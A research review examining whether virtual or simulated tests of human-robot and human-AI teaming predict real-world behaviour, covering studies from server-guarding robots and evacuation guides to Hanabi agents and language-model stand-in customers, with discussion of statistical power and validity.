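A simulator can be valid for one measurement and not for another. If engine noise in the real aircraft drowned out the tone, the third display might be no better than the second, and even the simulator's ranking of the displays would be wrong. The same simulator might still accurately measure how often pilots look at the map.

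Researchers can check absolute validity with one version of the task in each setting. To check relative validity, they need at least two versions, such as a plain display and a better one, so that they can compare the effect of the change across settings. Several of the comparisons with robots used only one version, so they could not check relative validity, even though researchers often run virtual tests to choose between designs.

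### Guarding servers on a real and a virtual campus

Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) believe that *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* is the first such comparison for a person working with several robots. They randomly assigned 28 people, most in their early twenties, to guard computer servers either in two real university buildings or in an on-screen copy of them.

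Each building had a server room, and one also had a monitoring room. A small wheeled robot patrolled each server room on a fixed route, sent video to the monitoring room and alerted the participant when it detected a hacker. A hacker needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over a server. A participant could stop the attack by coming within a metre in time. Securing the server again took 15 seconds after a stopped attack and 30 seconds after a successful one.

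The servers also heated up. Participants could cool a server from the monitoring room until it reached 80°C, but above that they had to go to it in person, and at 100°C it overheated. They therefore had to decide whether to stay by the monitors or move around.

The researchers built the virtual version from the building plans and gave the simulated robots the same speeds and patrol routes as the real ones. They timed each participant walking six metres and set the speed of that person's avatar to match. Each participant did three 15-minute trials, with pauses for SAGAT questions, and filled in Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale and NASA-TLX after each trial.

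These were the main results in the last trial. To calculate the mean ranks in the table, the researchers ranked all 28 people from lowest to highest, so two identical groups would each average 14.5.

| Measure | Real buildings | Virtual copy | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for keeping hackers out | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Trust (mean rank) | 15.4 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| Situation awareness (mean rank) | 14.2 | 14.8 | 0.84 |
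| Overall workload (0–100) | 69.6 | 58.3 | 0.046 |
| Mental demand (mean rank) | 10.2 | 18.8 | 0.004 |
| Physical demand (mean rank) | 19.9 | 9.1 | below 0.001 |

Trust, situation awareness and performance did not differ significantly between the virtual and real settings. The differences in mental and physical demand were large. If each virtual participant were compared with each real-world one, the virtual participant would rate mental demand higher in about 81 per cent of the pairs, counting ties as half. The difference in overall workload is less certain, because it only just reached significance in the last trial and the setting had no significant effect across all three trials.

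Participants in the real and virtual buildings also described the job differently, both in interviews and while they worked. Those in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room. One called the robots "glorified security cameras" and another "pagers". They often wanted to see a hacker for themselves even after an alert. Virtual participants patrolled more often and tended to describe the robots as assistants whose alerts had proved accurate. One called a robot "a pretty bad teammate" when it missed a hacker.

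### What 14 people per group can show

Dallas and colleagues conclude that a virtual simulation is a "high-fidelity proxy" for performance and general human factors, though people may reach the same results in different ways. The second claim has more support than the first.

With 14 people per group, the true difference must be about 1.1 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which is about 0.08 for the score against hackers. The experiment would miss a difference half that size about three times in four. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two settings are equivalent.

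Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the two settings differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would ignore. They then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the settings, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of error.

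If the researchers had chosen a margin of 0.04 for the score against hackers, about half a standard deviation, the test would have failed. The virtual group scored 0.03 higher, with a 90 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.08, and the upper end is twice the margin. With so few people, the test would have failed even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval would still have run from about −0.05 to 0.05. Each group would need about 70 people for an 80 per cent chance of passing when there is truly no difference.

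The right margin depends on what the test is for. If two displays differ by 20 points on a trust scale, a 5-point difference between simulator and reality probably won't change which display a designer chooses. The same difference could matter a great deal if a regulator has set a minimum score and a display passes by 3 points.

Dallas and colleagues also report that situation awareness predicted performance in the virtual version but not in the real one. A significant relationship in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the relationships differ. For the score against hackers, the coefficient was 0.72 in the virtual group and −1.85 in the real one. The 14 people in the real group were probably too few to estimate the coefficient, which would otherwise mean that people who knew more about the situation did considerably worse.

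In one of the null results, people at a screen reported about as much "presence", the feeling of being in the place, as people standing in the real buildings. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference, or the questionnaire may not measure presence. Either way, a high presence score for a simulator is weak evidence that people will behave naturally in it.

### The slow avatar

The difference in strategies may be a side effect of how people moved. Each avatar moved at its owner's walking speed, measured during a short, calm walk, and virtual participants complained about the pace, which one called "so so slow". The researchers asked participants in the real buildings not to run, but these participants could still hurry when an alert came in. Virtual participants could not hurry, so they had a good reason to be near the server rooms before an alert arrived. One said they patrolled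 because waiting in a server room would make them too slow.

Patrolling also took no physical effort in the virtual version, since participants only had to operate the controls. In the real buildings, 45 minutes of walking between rooms would have been tiring, so it made sense to stay by the monitors. Patrolling could also explain the higher mental demand in the virtual version, because people who patrol have to guess where the next hacker will appear.

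The strategies could also explain why people described the robots differently. To someone watching video in the monitoring room, the robot is in effect a camera. Someone walking between buildings depends more on its alerts and may be more likely to see it as an assistant. If so, the virtual setting changed people's view of the robots only indirectly, through their strategies, and a better way of moving around might remove the difference.

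To check this, the researchers could let the avatar speed up for short periods and see whether participants patrolled less. They could also count how many minutes each participant spent in each room. Their account of the strategies instead relies on how two researchers interpreted what participants said, and both knew which group each participant was in.

### Earlier comparisons with robots

In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had a wheeled robot guide 30 people, aged 19 to 78, around a small gallery with five paintings. Ten followed the real robot, ten followed a copy in a virtual-reality headset, and ten followed the copy on a screen, using a gamepad. Average trust was 84 out of 100 for the real robot, 79 in the headset and 82 on the screen. These differences were not statistically significant, but with groups this small, a comparison of two settings would reliably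 detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

The researchers also treated the distance people kept from the robot as a sign of trust. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot, 0.98 metres from the one in the headset and 1.98 metres from the one on the screen. By the fifth painting, the differences were no longer significant.

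The large initial distance on the screen probably had little to do with trust. The six people in that group who had never used a gamepad averaged 2.24 metres, compared with 1.58 metres for the four who had. Some were having trouble steering. A researcher who looked only at the distances might have concluded that people distrust robots on screens at first and then come to trust them.

Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, found that people preferred to be closer to a real robot than to a virtual one, and felt more discomfort with the virtual one. The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, according to the thesis behind the study (Li (2018), *Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world*). The result seems to conflict with Plomin and colleagues' conclusion that the setting made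 no difference to trust, but participants in that study also kept farther from the robot in the headset than from the real one on the way to the first painting.

Dallas and colleagues describe two more comparisons. Wijnen and colleagues found that, at first, people who did not see robots as social beings behaved less trustingly in virtual reality than in the real world, but the difference disappeared with experience. Weistroffer and colleagues studied people working beside a robot on either a real assembly line or a virtual one in a CAVE, a room with images projected on its walls. People on the real line completed more tasks and felt a greater need to adapt their behaviour to the robot.

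The trust questionnaires used by Dallas and by Plomin showed no significant difference between settings, but several behavioural measures did. People may trust virtual and real robots equally but act on that trust differently. Alternatively, behaviour may be more sensitive than questionnaire answers to awkward controls and distorted distances, as it was with the gamepad.

Differences in situation awareness between virtual and real settings can come from differences in the task. Dallas and colleagues cite a study by Adami and colleagues in which people trained in virtual reality to operate construction robots developed better situation awareness than people trained with real robots. The virtual trainees had seen dangerous robot failures that would be unsafe to stage with real machines. Horsch and colleagues gave people identical search-and-rescue tasks in both settings and found no significant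 difference in situation awareness.

### Following a robot out of a burning building

In research on robots that guide people out of buildings, virtual experiments seem to have produced the wrong result. Many people in those experiments stopped using a robot after it made one mistake, but in a staged fire in a real building, people followed a robot that had just made a mistake.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know this.

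The first experiment, with 106 people, offered a bonus of $1 per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The second, with 129 people, offered no bonus. Instead, it asked people to act as they would in a real emergency and gave them 60 seconds to "survive". These are the second-round results for people who had used the robot in the first:

| Second round | After a good robot | After a failed robot |
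|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used the robot again | 83% | 70% |
| Bonus: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency: used the robot again | 97% | 50% |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90% | 35% |

When offered a bonus, many people used a robot again after it had failed, even though they didn't trust it. Several said they were curious, and only about half of all participants in that experiment ranked money as their main motivation. In the imaginary emergency, behaviour matched reported trust more closely. The second experiment also used a different-looking robot and different participants, so the emergency may not explain the whole change. But the two experiments show that both the story around a virtual task and the robot's performance can affect reliance.

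The physical experiment took place in an office building filled with artificial smoke. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how a robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. The whole project had 42 volunteers, mostly students. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

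After the volunteers had been reading in the conference room for a while, smoke set off an alarm in the hallway. The robot pointed them to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked doorway they had come in by. All of them followed it, even when it had performed badly earlier. People began to question the robot only in versions of the experiment where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

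The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The virtual experiments had time pressure too, but they differed from the staged fire in many other ways. Online participants decided calmly between rounds whether they wanted a robot, while the volunteers in the staged fire faced smoke and a brightly lit robot already pointing the way. The virtual robot had failed at the same job it was about to do again, and in the emergency experiment its users had "died" as a result, whereas the real robot had only done badly at finding a conference room. The volunteers also knew they were on a university campus with researchers nearby, and some may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger.

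The virtual experiments also excluded failures that people were slow to notice. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this version because the sessions took too long. The pilot results suggest that people can depend too much on a virtual robot as well, at least until they realise it has failed.

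*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports much closer agreement between an earlier physical experiment and a virtual-reality copy of it. In both versions, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust closely matched across the two versions, which suggests that differences in the task, more than the virtual setting, produced the earlier contrast.

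The agreement between the two versions is limited evidence. If nearly everyone follows the robot in both, as in the Georgia Tech building, the exit choices will match even if things that would change people's minds in a real setting have no effect in the virtual one. The physical version was also a staged emergency, and Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a virtual or a physical imitation comes closer to how people would behave in a real fire.

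### Takeovers and traffic

Takeovers in a simulator and on the road are straightforward to compare when they are not urgent. *Transition to manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared drivers in a simulator with a smaller group who drove a Tesla on a public motorway. The car prompted both groups to take back control in non-emergency situations. Drivers generally took control faster on the road, but the researchers found strong correlations between the two settings and concluded that the simulator had good relative validity.

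The faster times on the road fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people react more slowly in a simulator because they feel little risk. If they are right, a carmaker that used simulator times to decide how early to warn drivers would warn them earlier than necessary for routine takeovers. Assuming the same for emergencies would be unsafe, because a frightened driver may react sooner but steer worse.

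Results are also mixed on whether pedestrians behave the same way around traffic in virtual reality as they do in reality. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, cites one study in which people crossed the street through gaps of similar size in both settings but waited longer before crossing in virtual reality. Another study found riskier crossing in virtual reality. A road designer using the first study's simulation would get roughly the right gap size but overestimate the waiting time, so validity again depends on the measurement.

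### What a real flight adds

The Canadian company Ribbit has tested its autonomous flight software in a small two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023 to study how the crew's trust in the software changed. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, then estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

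By their account, the required level rose during take-off as the aircraft accelerated and shook. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot became more stressed and trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. The required level was highest during landing. Trust gradually grew in level flight, where the software held course more precisely than the pilots did.

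Some flights included deliberate oscillations to measure the aircraft's stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. Pilots who don't feel the motion might have less reason to treat the two cases differently, so tests in a simulator with a fixed seat could fail to show this difference.

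The pilots also took over for reasons unrelated to safety. The software braked and accelerated gently on the ground, and impatient pilots sometimes preferred to steer to the runway by hand. Counting these takeovers as distrust would overstate how much the pilots distrusted the software.

Ribbit's crews flew all the tests in simulation first, but Wang and colleagues report no trust ratings from those flights, so trust can't be compared between the two settings. The ratings of the real flights came later, from people who could see in the videos when they had disengaged the software or reached for the switch, so some agreement between the ratings and this behaviour is inevitable. A matched comparison would require the same pilots to rate their trust at the same points of the same manoeuvres in both settings, while a camera recorded their hands.

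### Why people behave differently in the two settings

The lack of danger is the most obvious explanation. It probably matters in the aircraft, and it is hard to remedy. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, used virtual reality partly because physical evacuation experiments are difficult and expensive. Robinette and colleagues concede that people sitting at home are unlikely to feel the adrenaline of a real emergency, even if they try hard to "survive".

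Danger cannot explain every difference between virtual and real settings. Participants used different strategies in the two versions of the server task, even though neither version put anyone at risk. Li and colleagues' participants felt more discomfort with the virtual robot, although it could not bump into them.

Missing or distorted bodily cues explain those results better. *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* points out that a headset's screens stay at a fixed distance from the eyes, so the eyes do not have to refocus for near and distant objects. People therefore get less information about depth and may misjudge size. The headset also narrows their field of view. A person who can't tell exactly how far away a robot is, or can't see it without turning their head, may reasonably keep more distance. Researchers could test this by asking people to estimate their distance from the robot before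 they approach it.

Dallas and colleagues cite a study by Sakib and colleagues in which a drone task was more mentally demanding in virtual reality than outdoors. People outdoors had higher skin conductance and skin temperature, which the researchers attribute to conditions such as wind and humidity. A difference in skin conductance between the two settings might therefore reflect the weather rather than stress or distrust.

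Simulator sickness is a form of motion sickness that people can get when they see movement that their inner ear does not register. The usual measure is a 1993 questionnaire by Kennedy and colleagues covering 16 symptoms, such as nausea and eyestrain. A nauseous driver may turn their head less, drive more cautiously or report more workload and frustration. Dallas and colleagues measured trust, workload and presence but not sickness, so sickness could have been one source of mental demand, although it is usually milder on a desktop screen than in a headset.

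Sickness can also bias results by making people drop out. Suppose 40 drivers would average 3.0 seconds to take back control, but eight who would have averaged 4.0 seconds feel sick and leave. The remaining 32 average 2.75 seconds, so the simulator seems to make drivers faster when it has only removed some of the slow ones. Researchers should report how many people dropped out and compare their age and experience with those of the people who stayed.

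Novelty would explain why some differences shrink with time, as they did in the gallery and in Wijnen and colleagues' study. People in a headset may be getting used to the headset, the robot and the task at the same time. Plomin and colleagues gave people only about two minutes to practise in an empty virtual room. Longer practice with the controls before the robot appears would remove much of this effect without making the robot familiar. Novelty matters less for professional operators, who will have used a simulator many times, but it could distort a study of first impressions.

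Differences in the task are the best-supported explanation. They explain much of the difference between the two kinds of evacuation experiment, and plausibly the results of the patrols on the virtual campus. They are also the easiest to overlook, because two tasks can have the same floor plan, robots and rules but differ in how tiring it is to cross a corridor.

To find out whether such differences matter for choosing a design, researchers would need to test the same design change in both settings. In the example of the pilot and the drone, they could assign pilots to four groups, with one group using the plain display and another using the display with the planned route in both the simulator and real aircraft. They would then check whether the new display had the same effect in both settings. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80 per cent power requires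 about 130 people in total, but detecting a difference of that size between the display's effects in the two settings requires about 500. Having each pilot use both displays would reduce the number, if the order of the displays had little effect on trust.

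## Tests with simulated operators compared with tests on real people

Few testers can recruit hundreds of pilots, so many run a constructive simulation, in which a simulated operator replaces the pilot. Testers can build this operator in several ways, and each leaves out different parts of human behavior.

### Five ways to imitate an operator

The simplest simulated operator follows fixed rules. The tester writes the rules and chooses a few numbers for them, for example "if the drone's confidence falls below 70 per cent, wait three seconds and recall it". At each step the program reads the state of the simulated world and applies the rules. It cannot misread a display, lose interest or do anything else unless the rules include it.

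A task-time model breaks the operator's job into steps. One of the best known is the US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool). The analyst lists the tasks in order and gives each one a range of times, a chance of error, and scores for its demands on the eyes, ears, mind and hands. The program picks a random time for each task from its range and shows where work accumulates.

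Suppose a pilot takes an average of 2 seconds to read an alert, 4 to find the drone on the map, 10 to choose a new route and 3 to send it. If four drones each raise an alert once a minute, the pilot gets one every 15 seconds but needs 19 seconds to deal with it, so the queue will grow throughout the mission. An analyst can discover this with a simulated operator before anyone has built the console, but won't discover that pilots will start approving routes without reading them unless the analyst has thought to include that behavior.

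Cognitive models are more detailed because they simulate the mental processes behind an operator's actions. The best known is ACT-R, which ran the software pilot in the three-person drone crews. It simulates memory, attention and decisions, as well as the time it takes to see a signal and press a key. The modeller supplies the facts and rules for a particular job. The model can then make some errors that nobody scripted, such as failing to recall a fuel level that was last on the screen two minutes ago. It doesn't simulate fear or boredom unless the modeller adds a theory of them. The evidence behind a model can also be limited. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009), in *The Oz of Wizard*, praise an ACT-R model of how a young child learns hide and seek, but its builders had observed only one child.

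Researchers can train a neural network on recordings of people at work instead of writing a theory. The network takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each action a person might take next. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. It needs plenty of recordings, and its output is unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

Finally, a language model can play the operator, given a written description of the role and goal. It takes in the conversation so far, or a description of the situation, and produces messages or commands. Unlike a set of rules, it can respond to events that nobody anticipated. But its response time depends on the computer's speed rather than on how fast a person thinks, and a real person in the same role might write something quite different.

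### What forty hours of testing yields

If 30 pilots each flew four 20-minute missions, they would complete 120 runs in 40 hours of simulator time. A constructive simulation running 100 times faster than real time would finish each mission in 12 seconds, so one computer could complete 12,000 runs in the same 40 hours. In *Managing the Complexity of Collaborative Simulation-Based Human-in-the-Loop Experimentation*, Prochnow and Portigue (2021) draw on more than 60 experiments at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They point out that participants' available time limits the number of runs, so testers should have a good idea beforehand of what they will learn from each one.

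More runs reduce sampling error, the chance variation in an estimate from a limited number of runs, but do not correct a wrong model of the operator. Suppose real pilots would override the drone in 30 per cent of missions in this simulator, but the simulated pilot is too patient and does so in only 20 per cent. More runs will tend to bring the estimate closer to 20 per cent.

| | 120 runs with pilots | 12,000 simulated runs | 1 million simulated runs |
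|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% margin of error | ±8 points | ±0.7 points | ±0.08 points |
| Error from the wrong model | None | 10 points | 10 points |

The million runs give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. The pilots' estimate is centred on the right number but is less precise than it looks, because four missions by the same pilot tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between those missions is 0.5, the margin of error widens from 8 points to about 13.

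Many runs are still useful for finding rare events. A combination of fog, a lost data link and low fuel that occurs once in 2,000 missions would appear about six times in 12,000 runs, but 120 runs would have only a 6 per cent chance of including it. Testers can also use the extra runs to vary the assumption they are least sure of. If the same drone design performs best whether the simulated pilot overrides it in 10 per cent of missions or in 50, they can choose it without knowing the true override rate.

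### Simulated soldiers beside a field test

The most direct check is to have simulated and real operators do the same job. *Human-robot interaction modeling and simulation of supervisory control and situational awareness* (Johnson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2010) describes such a comparison, made during a field test in which soldiers operated crewed and uncrewed ground vehicles. Simulated soldiers carried out the same tasks in a detailed virtual environment. Their performance predicted that of the real soldiers in some respects, including situation awareness, but diverged in others. The abstract doesn't name the measures that diverged or give the size of any difference, so it's unclear how close the match was even where the simulation predicted performance.

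Johnson and colleagues attribute the mixed results largely to the quality of their assumptions and their information about how soldiers work. They could explain the failures using the soldiers' survey answers, the experimenters' observations and gaps in knowledge they had already identified. But explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting it, so a stronger test would be to correct the model and then predict the results of a second field test.

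The researchers designed their simulated soldiers to represent average soldiers, which can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose soldiers take 7 seconds on average to stop a robot, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and have to do it within 10. A simulated soldier who always takes 7 seconds will never be late, but real soldiers will be late about 16 per cent of the time if their times follow a normal curve. The model therefore has to include variation between people and within the same person from one moment to the next.

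### Cloned partners in the kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) paired AI agents first with simulated people and then with real ones in a simplified version of the kitchen game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way and others that forced them to divide the work.

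For each kitchen, the researchers took about 16 recorded games between people, split them into two sets and trained a cloned player on each. They used one clone as a training partner for the AI agents and the other as a stand-in for a human when testing the agents. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into a wall or another player, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

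Agents that trained only with other AI agents scored very well with those partners but far worse with the test clone. An agent that trained with the other clone did much better with it. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Tests with the clone therefore predicted the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size, so in the terms used for simulators they had relative but not absolute validity.

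Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with people because people adapt. In one kitchen, some agents kept trying to carry the soup along a particular path even when their partner was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, which a clone couldn't do because it didn't learn during a game. That is plausible, but the gap may also have been smaller because the two sets of results come from slightly different agents. The researchers improved the agents' training after the user study and updated only the simulation results.

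Real people also did things that no clone did. Many barely tried to cook and instead watched the agent or stood in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. The researchers removed 41 of about 300 games, including these uncooperative ones and some that were incomplete. When they put the uncooperative games back, the clone-trained agent's lead over one of its two rivals fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing these games makes sense for measuring cooperation, but soldiers may well test a new robot's limits in the same way, so a test of how it will perform in service should include such behaviour.

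Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when it based its predictions on an exact copy of the partner. When it used one clone to predict another, the program and its partner often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing, although both clones came from the same pool of players. A simulated operator can therefore imitate people well on average and still give misleading results for an agent that relies on the operator's exact behaviour.

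In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, but the AI agent ruins it by putting onions in the pot. The agent had trained with many simulated partners, but none of them preferred tomatoes. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that agents trained with a model of a person can score well when tested with a similar model without being any better with real people, so the study did not use simulated people to judge those agents.

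A team's score can also hide changes in how people behave. In one of the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner, but the team's performance did not change. A simulated partner that always played the same way would have produced the same flat score without this shift in the division of work.

Newer agents narrow the gap by adjusting to the person they are playing with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a test of such an agent with 119 participants. It achieved higher team scores than two rival agents, and participants trusted it more than one of them. Researchers who train agents with simulated partners still test them with people afterward. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025)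 reports tests with 40 people, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports tests with 73, who also rated how frustrating each agent was.

### Good scores with an unpopular partner

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to lay cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints. A player therefore has to work out why their partner gave a particular hint.

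Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published average scores for programs that play the game. Three of them had scores with every kind of partner:

| Program | With a copy of itself | With other AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
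| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The scores come from different studies under different conditions, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX scored far better than Intentional AI in tests with AI partners and much worse in tests with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

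In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows written rules. Participants did not know which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. However, participants trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and preferred playing with it. Experienced players rated Other-Play especially badly.

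Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot. Participants complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. Some found it undemanding to play with, but only because they had given up trying to work with it. Without their comments, a low workload score would have looked like a good result.

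A constructive test with AI partners would have recorded the scores but not the irritation. The irritation matters more when operators have more choice about how they use the system. A pilot who finds a drone exasperating may switch it off or stop sending it information, in which case its good record with simulated partners is irrelevant.

Siu, Peña and colleagues ran a later study with 241 people and eight programs. Their paper, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), tests whether measurements from games between programs can predict how people will rate each program as a teammate. People rated some newer learned programs higher than the rule-based ones, so they don't dislike all software that has learned to play by itself.

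The predictions were poor. One program played at random, and everyone disliked it. Without that program, a program's average score with a copy of itself had a correlation of 0.17 with people's ratings, and its average score with a range of other programs had no significant correlation. The best predictor, a measure of how strongly one player's action influenced the next player's, had a correlation of 0.33, or about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. These figures may not hold for other programs. Although many people gave ratings, there were only seven programs to compare, and a measure can easily correlate with the ratings of so few programs by chance.

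The researchers also estimate that people's ratings drop by 9 points out of 35 for each additional 1 per cent of moves in which a program discards a card it knows it could play. But none of the seven programs did this in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves in games with other programs, so the estimate extends beyond the data. The general point that people dislike these mistakes is easier to accept, because they also pressed a "questionable move" button after many of them, and one obvious mistake may harm a partnership more than losing several points.

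Simulated partners remain useful because they allow fair comparisons between programs, which are difficult when each research team recruits its own participants. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers stand-ins for human Hanabi players, built from recorded games and further training, as cheap test partners that behave the same way for every team. The organisers keep the stand-ins private so that nobody can tune a program to them. Researchers still need to check that a program's rank with the stand-ins matches its rank with people.

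### Language models as stand-in users

Language models now often stand in for people in tests of AI agents. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database, which a program then checks. Customers give the agent instructions, respond to its mistakes and decide when to give up, though they don't supervise it as a pilot supervises a drone.

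Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 language models, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose language models it did better, and the highest figure was 77.8 per cent. The behaviour of GPT-4o, one of the models tested, shows some of the differences:

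| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at the start, while people often waited for the agent to ask for an order number. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". They combined measures of behaviour, success and ratings into an index of similarity to people, where 100 is a perfect match. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best language model scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people also scored below the human groups.

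The problem is also hard to fix with better instructions. Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried this on only 50 tasks, so better instructions may still work.

The human participants were only pretending to be customers and had no flight to catch or money to lose. Real customers might be angrier or give up sooner, so the true gap could be larger.

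People and the automatic check often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses much of what people care about. They are probably right about things like effort and the flow of the conversation. But a customer who can't see the database may not notice that the agent has booked the wrong flight, so people's judgements are not always the better measure of success.

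*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The same agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of the shopping tasks when one language model played the customer and 75.9 per cent when another did. A company could therefore improve its agent's score by about nine percentage points by changing only the model that plays the customer.

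The researchers then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty. They ran each task five times with simulated customers and set its difficulty level by the number of successes, from none to five, with three tasks at each level. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent by design. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent. The gaps at individual difficulty levels were larger, averaging 15.1 percentage points, but they partly cancelled out in the overall average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 39.0 per cent with people.

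Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20 per cent of the time will fail it five times in a row about one time in three, so even a perfect imitation of a customer would seem to underestimate success on the "hardest" tasks. The 60 per cent figure also comes from only 15 simulated conversations, so its margin of error is about 25 points. Rerunning the simulated customers on the chosen tasks would show how much of the pattern remains.

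The differences between groups of people are more convincing, because everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers' average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Tests with a single simulated customer would not have shown that the agent served some people worse than others. Air forces whose pilots come from several countries, or give orders in a second language, could face the same problem with a simulated pilot.

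A simulated user can also fail by not following the tester's instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores whether the language model playing the user follows its assigned role, separately from how well the agent performs. The most common failure hardly affected the agent's score, so a tester who looked only at that score would probably miss it. The benchmark does not measure realism, so a simulated pilot that followed every instruction could score well and still be far more patient than any real pilot.

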